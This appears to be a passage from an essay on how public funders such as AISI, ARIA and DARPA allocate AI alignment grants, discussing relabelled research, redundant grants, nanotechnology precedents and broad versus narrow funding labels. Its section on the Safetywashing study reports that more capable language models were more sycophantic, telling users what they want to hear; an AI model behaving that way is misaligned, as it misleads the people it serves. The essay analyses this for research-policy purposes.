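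A reviewer who suspects relabelling should check whether the method would change if the proposal didn't mention alignment. If the team that studies customer satisfaction with chatbots would still recruit the same users, ask them the same questions and report the same ratings, it has only relabelled its work. Checking this takes some expertise and more than a few minutes per proposal.

Funders can also discourage relabelling. A university that enters a relabelled abstract in AI Forge uses up its only place in that round, so colleagues with a better project have a reason to object. ARIA's Blue Teams must prove security properties and face a Red Team every eight weeks, and a team that had only changed its vocabulary couldn't do that for long. AISI pays in arrears against milestones, which deters teams that would do no work, but a relabelled project can still meet its own milestones.

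### What happened with nanotechnology

The US National Nanotechnology Initiative, launched in 2000, gave researchers a much larger incentive. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*, Congress appropriated about $20.9 billion for nanotechnology research from 2001 to 2015, an average of $1.4 billion a year.

The label "nanotechnology" drew complaints early. In *Nano a gigantic label* (2003), Eric Drexler, who had made the word famous, called it "little more than a marketing term" and said that scientists were applying it to work they had done for decades. Drexler was not neutral, because he had promoted a far more ambitious idea of machines that build objects atom by atom. *A Map of the Nanoworld* also describes researchers who had learnt to fit their work to whatever terms were in fashion, though its evidence is anecdotal.

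For *Toxicology as a nanoscience?*, Kurath and Maasen (2006) interviewed fifteen leading scientists in Germany, the Netherlands, Switzerland and the United States who studied the health effects of very small particles. They found that toxicologists were entering nanoscience while continuing their previous research and defining their topics only vaguely.

Funding this apparent relabelling may not have been a mistake. Particle toxicology grew out of research on hazards such as asbestos and coal mining, and a government worried about people inhaling nanoparticles would want those specialists, whose old work could serve the new goal. A better objection is that they might have studied the same particles anyway, which would make the grants redundant. The interviews can't show how common any of this was, because Kurath and Maasen chose people for what they could contribute, not as a representative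 sample.

A complexity theorist whose earlier results turn out to be useful for debate is in much the same position as the toxicologists. Relabeling the work as alignment is honest if the results really help, even if the theorist had never thought about AI.

*Still funded, no longer counted* (2026) examines how NIH's reviews of its awards in 2025 changed what the government counts as minority health research. It distinguishes edits to a sentence, to the form of a name, to the population named and to the research itself. Only the last kind changes what scientists study. A project could likewise lose the word "alignment" from its summary and continue the same research, but keyword counts would then miss it.

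### Good projects that funders turn down

AISI rejected more than 700 proposals, and some of them were probably better than some of those it funded. In the *TASTE* experiment, experts' preferences between safety proposals agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance, so luck must play some part in which proposals near a cut-off get funded. But this is a problem with expert judgement in general. The label causes such mistakes only when its wording leads reviewers to reject a good project or stops a team from applying.

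Other rules often matter more than the label. Bei Jiang's Canadian institute was not eligible to lead a project, and renaming DARPA's challenges would not have changed that.

Reviewers' habits can also send money to the wrong projects. *When Excellence Stops Producing Knowledge* (2026), an essay by a researcher who has written proposals and served on panels, says that brilliant researchers lose funding because they acknowledge uncertainty, while mediocre projects win with detailed work plans and concrete deliverables. This is one person's experience, but the worry is plausible for alignment theory, where results are hard to schedule.

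Useful work that falls outside one funder's scope can also still get funded if another funder takes it. ARIA's programme excludes studies of how persuasive chatbots mislead people, but AISI invited them. *Scientific Grant Funding* (2022), a review of research on grants, recommends judging funders together, as a portfolio that should cover as many areas and stages of research as possible. By that standard, AISI's decision not to repeat the Alignment Project in 2026 may have kept more good projects from being funded than any wording in the original call did.

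### Work that would have happened anyway

Funders are partly responsible for redundant grants because they ask for proof that a project will work. In *How scientists interpret and address funding criteria*, one researcher said applicants "practically have to have half the grant done" before they get the money. Others felt they had completed much of the research before submitting. AISI's feasibility criterion could have favoured such applicants, though AISI also invited people who were only starting to explore the subject.

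The money may still pay for something new. *‘Science by consensus’ impedes scientific creativity and progress*, an opinion article on biomedical funding, says that investigators may use an existing grant to produce preliminary data for their next application instead of running the experiments they promised. An alignment fund might then pay for the start of a medical imaging project, and reading the original proposal wouldn't reveal this.

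ARIA cancelled its machine-learning area because the work risked being redundant, and DARPA's case for AI Forge depends on the claim that the market wouldn't pay for the work.

*Scientific Grant Funding* recommends comparing the people who receive grants with similar people who don't. It cites a study of applicants to a US Department of Energy grant scheme for small businesses, which found that an early-stage award roughly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital.

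AISI could do something similar with the 41 teams it shortlisted but did not fund. If half of them had done the proposed work anyway by 2028, roughly half of the funded projects might also have gone ahead without AISI. With so few teams, the estimate could be off by about 15 percentage points by chance. AISI also presumably chose the stronger teams, which would have found it easier to get other money. Even so, this would be much better evidence than asking the winners whether they needed the grant.

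### Safety research that mainly improves capabilities

A more specific criticism is that much AI safety research mainly makes AI more capable. If so, an alignment grant could miss its purpose and also fund work that companies already have good reason to pay for.

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tested a version of this charge. They took language models' scores on twelve tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions, and used principal component analysis to find the single scale on which the models differed most. For the 26 chat models, this scale captured about 71% of the variation. They then ranked the models by general ability and by their scores on each safety test, and calculated how closely the two rankings matched. A correlation of 100% means the order was identical, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tended to score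 worse on safety.

| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with general ability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| QuALITY | Understands long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives helpful answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Gives answers that users prefer | 62.1% |
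| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. MT-Bench, which Ren and colleagues treat as a measure of alignment, therefore correlated about as strongly with the ability tests as they did with one another. A company could train a larger model, see its MT-Bench score rise and advertise the result as progress on alignment, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

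By contrast, more capable models were more sycophantic, meaning they were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. Ordinary commercial progress was therefore making the problem worse, and on that evidence public money for reducing sycophancy would be hard to call redundant.

These figures are now mostly of historical interest, because the models tested, including Llama-3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, are far weaker than current ones and the correlations may have changed. A correlation between test scores also doesn't show that a project to improve alignment is capabilities research. Expensive cars tend to have both powerful engines and good brakes, but an engineer who improves brakes isn't doing engine research. Similarly, the scores may be correlated because the companies that build the most capable models also do the most alignment training. Ren and colleagues partly address this by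 testing base models, which have not had that training. Among those models, MT-Bench scores still had a 64.2% correlation with general ability.

The criticism applies to some of the research AISI invited. QuALITY and GPQA are common in experiments on scalable oversight, and Ren and colleagues argue that many methods developed with such tests are repackaged ways of improving general ability. This objection would apply to a debate experiment that reports only more correct answers on GPQA, but not to a proof about how long the estimator takes to run, since the proof doesn't make any model better at answering questions.

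The choice of measure could matter just as much for AI Forge. DARPA wants models that can estimate their own uncertainty, and researchers often measure this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a model's confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). If model A is right 60% of the time and always gives its confidence as 60%, its score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. If model B is right 90% of the time but always gives its confidence as 99%, its score is 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.99², or about 0.098. Lower scores are better, so model B wins even though only model A's confidence matches its accuracy.

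Ren and colleagues found that, among chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure that isolates calibration (the match between confidence and accuracy). An AI Forge team could therefore improve its Brier score by using a more accurate model, without reducing overconfidence.

They recommend that anyone who publishes a safety test also report its correlation with general ability. A funder could make a similar request of grant holders, for example by asking for a new method's results at a fixed level of ability. For the Stanford optimiser, this would help distinguish better steering from faster training. Not every project can meet this requirement, and a low correlation doesn't show that a test measures anything important.

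### Broad labels and narrow ones

*Umbrella Terms as Mediators in the Governance of emerging Science and Technology* (Rip and Voß, 2013) explains why funders and scientists like broad labels. Scientists can use a term such as "nanotechnology" to raise money for a new field by promising something society wants, but they then face pressure to take that promise seriously. On this view, a theorist who adopts the word "alignment" to win a grant may face similar pressure to think about alignment.

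A broad label can also signal that the money will last. In Physics Today's *US nano thrust tilts toward technology transfer*, the scientist Glotzer argued that the nanotechnology initiative showed researchers the field was worth their "best ideas" and "brightest minds". *Scientific Grant Funding* gives an example from genetics, for which NIH created a review group in 1958. The group also organised symposia and helped to set the field's research standards, and applications grew about tenfold within twenty years. Genetics was advancing quickly anyway, so the group was not the only cause of that growth.

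Broad funding categories also allow for unexpected results. Ronald Rivest's NSF grant was titled "concrete computational complexity", and he and two colleagues used the money to develop RSA encryption. A call for research on secure online shopping would not have funded this work, because nobody was shopping online yet.

A broad funding call may be worthwhile even if some grants go to irrelevant projects. Suppose each of 60 projects has an independent 3% chance of producing a major advance in alignment. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.97⁶⁰, or 84%. If a third of the projects turn out to be irrelevant, it falls to 70%. That loss matters, but a narrower call could easily do worse if it excluded the two or three best ideas. The calculation is too optimistic if many projects depend on the same assumption, such as that debate works as an alignment method.

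A broad promise is risky to fund because failed projects don't count as evidence against it. Rip and Voß describe research on the "information superhighway" of the 1990s, in which governments blamed failed projects on particular circumstances and invested in more projects instead of reconsidering the idea. "Alignment" could protect a research programme in the same way, because the goal could still be worthwhile after almost any disappointing result.

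Narrow labels are easier to check. According to *Scientific Grant Funding*, they make most sense when a funder can specify what it wants, as DARPA often can because the Defense Department will buy the results. They are riskier when nobody knows which approach will work. For many years, NIH's funding for Alzheimer's disease focused mainly on the theory that clumps of a protein called beta-amyloid cause it, to the detriment of other explanations. Drugs based on the theory then failed repeatedly. Alignment seems closer to the Alzheimer's case, since researchers still disagree about how a dangerous system would come about.

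The Alignment Project delivered part of what defenders of broad labels promise. It attracted established economists and physicists, and it funded several approaches that don't depend on one another. Its screening of applications is harder to assess. Specialists rejected most applications at the first stage, but the optimiser and the work on adapting to users' preferences still got through. It is too early to tell whether these two were mistakes or sensible gambles.

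ARIA defined Safeguarded AI by a method, then changed the programme's purpose within two years. So, contrary to the usual argument against narrow labels, the scope did not tie ARIA to its original theory of how to make AI safe. It still committed ARIA to formal proof, and nothing in the programme's design would have led ARIA to fund psychologists instead.

DARPA revises its challenges every six months so that it can drop bad ideas quickly, but frequent changes of terms burden applicants. European funders' move from "ethical, legal and social aspects" to "responsible research and innovation" prompted an article titled *Adapt or perish?*, and AI Forge applicants may face similar pressure to adapt twice a year. Revision also helps only if DARPA is willing to question its own assumptions, such as its view that systems that keep learning are worth the risk.
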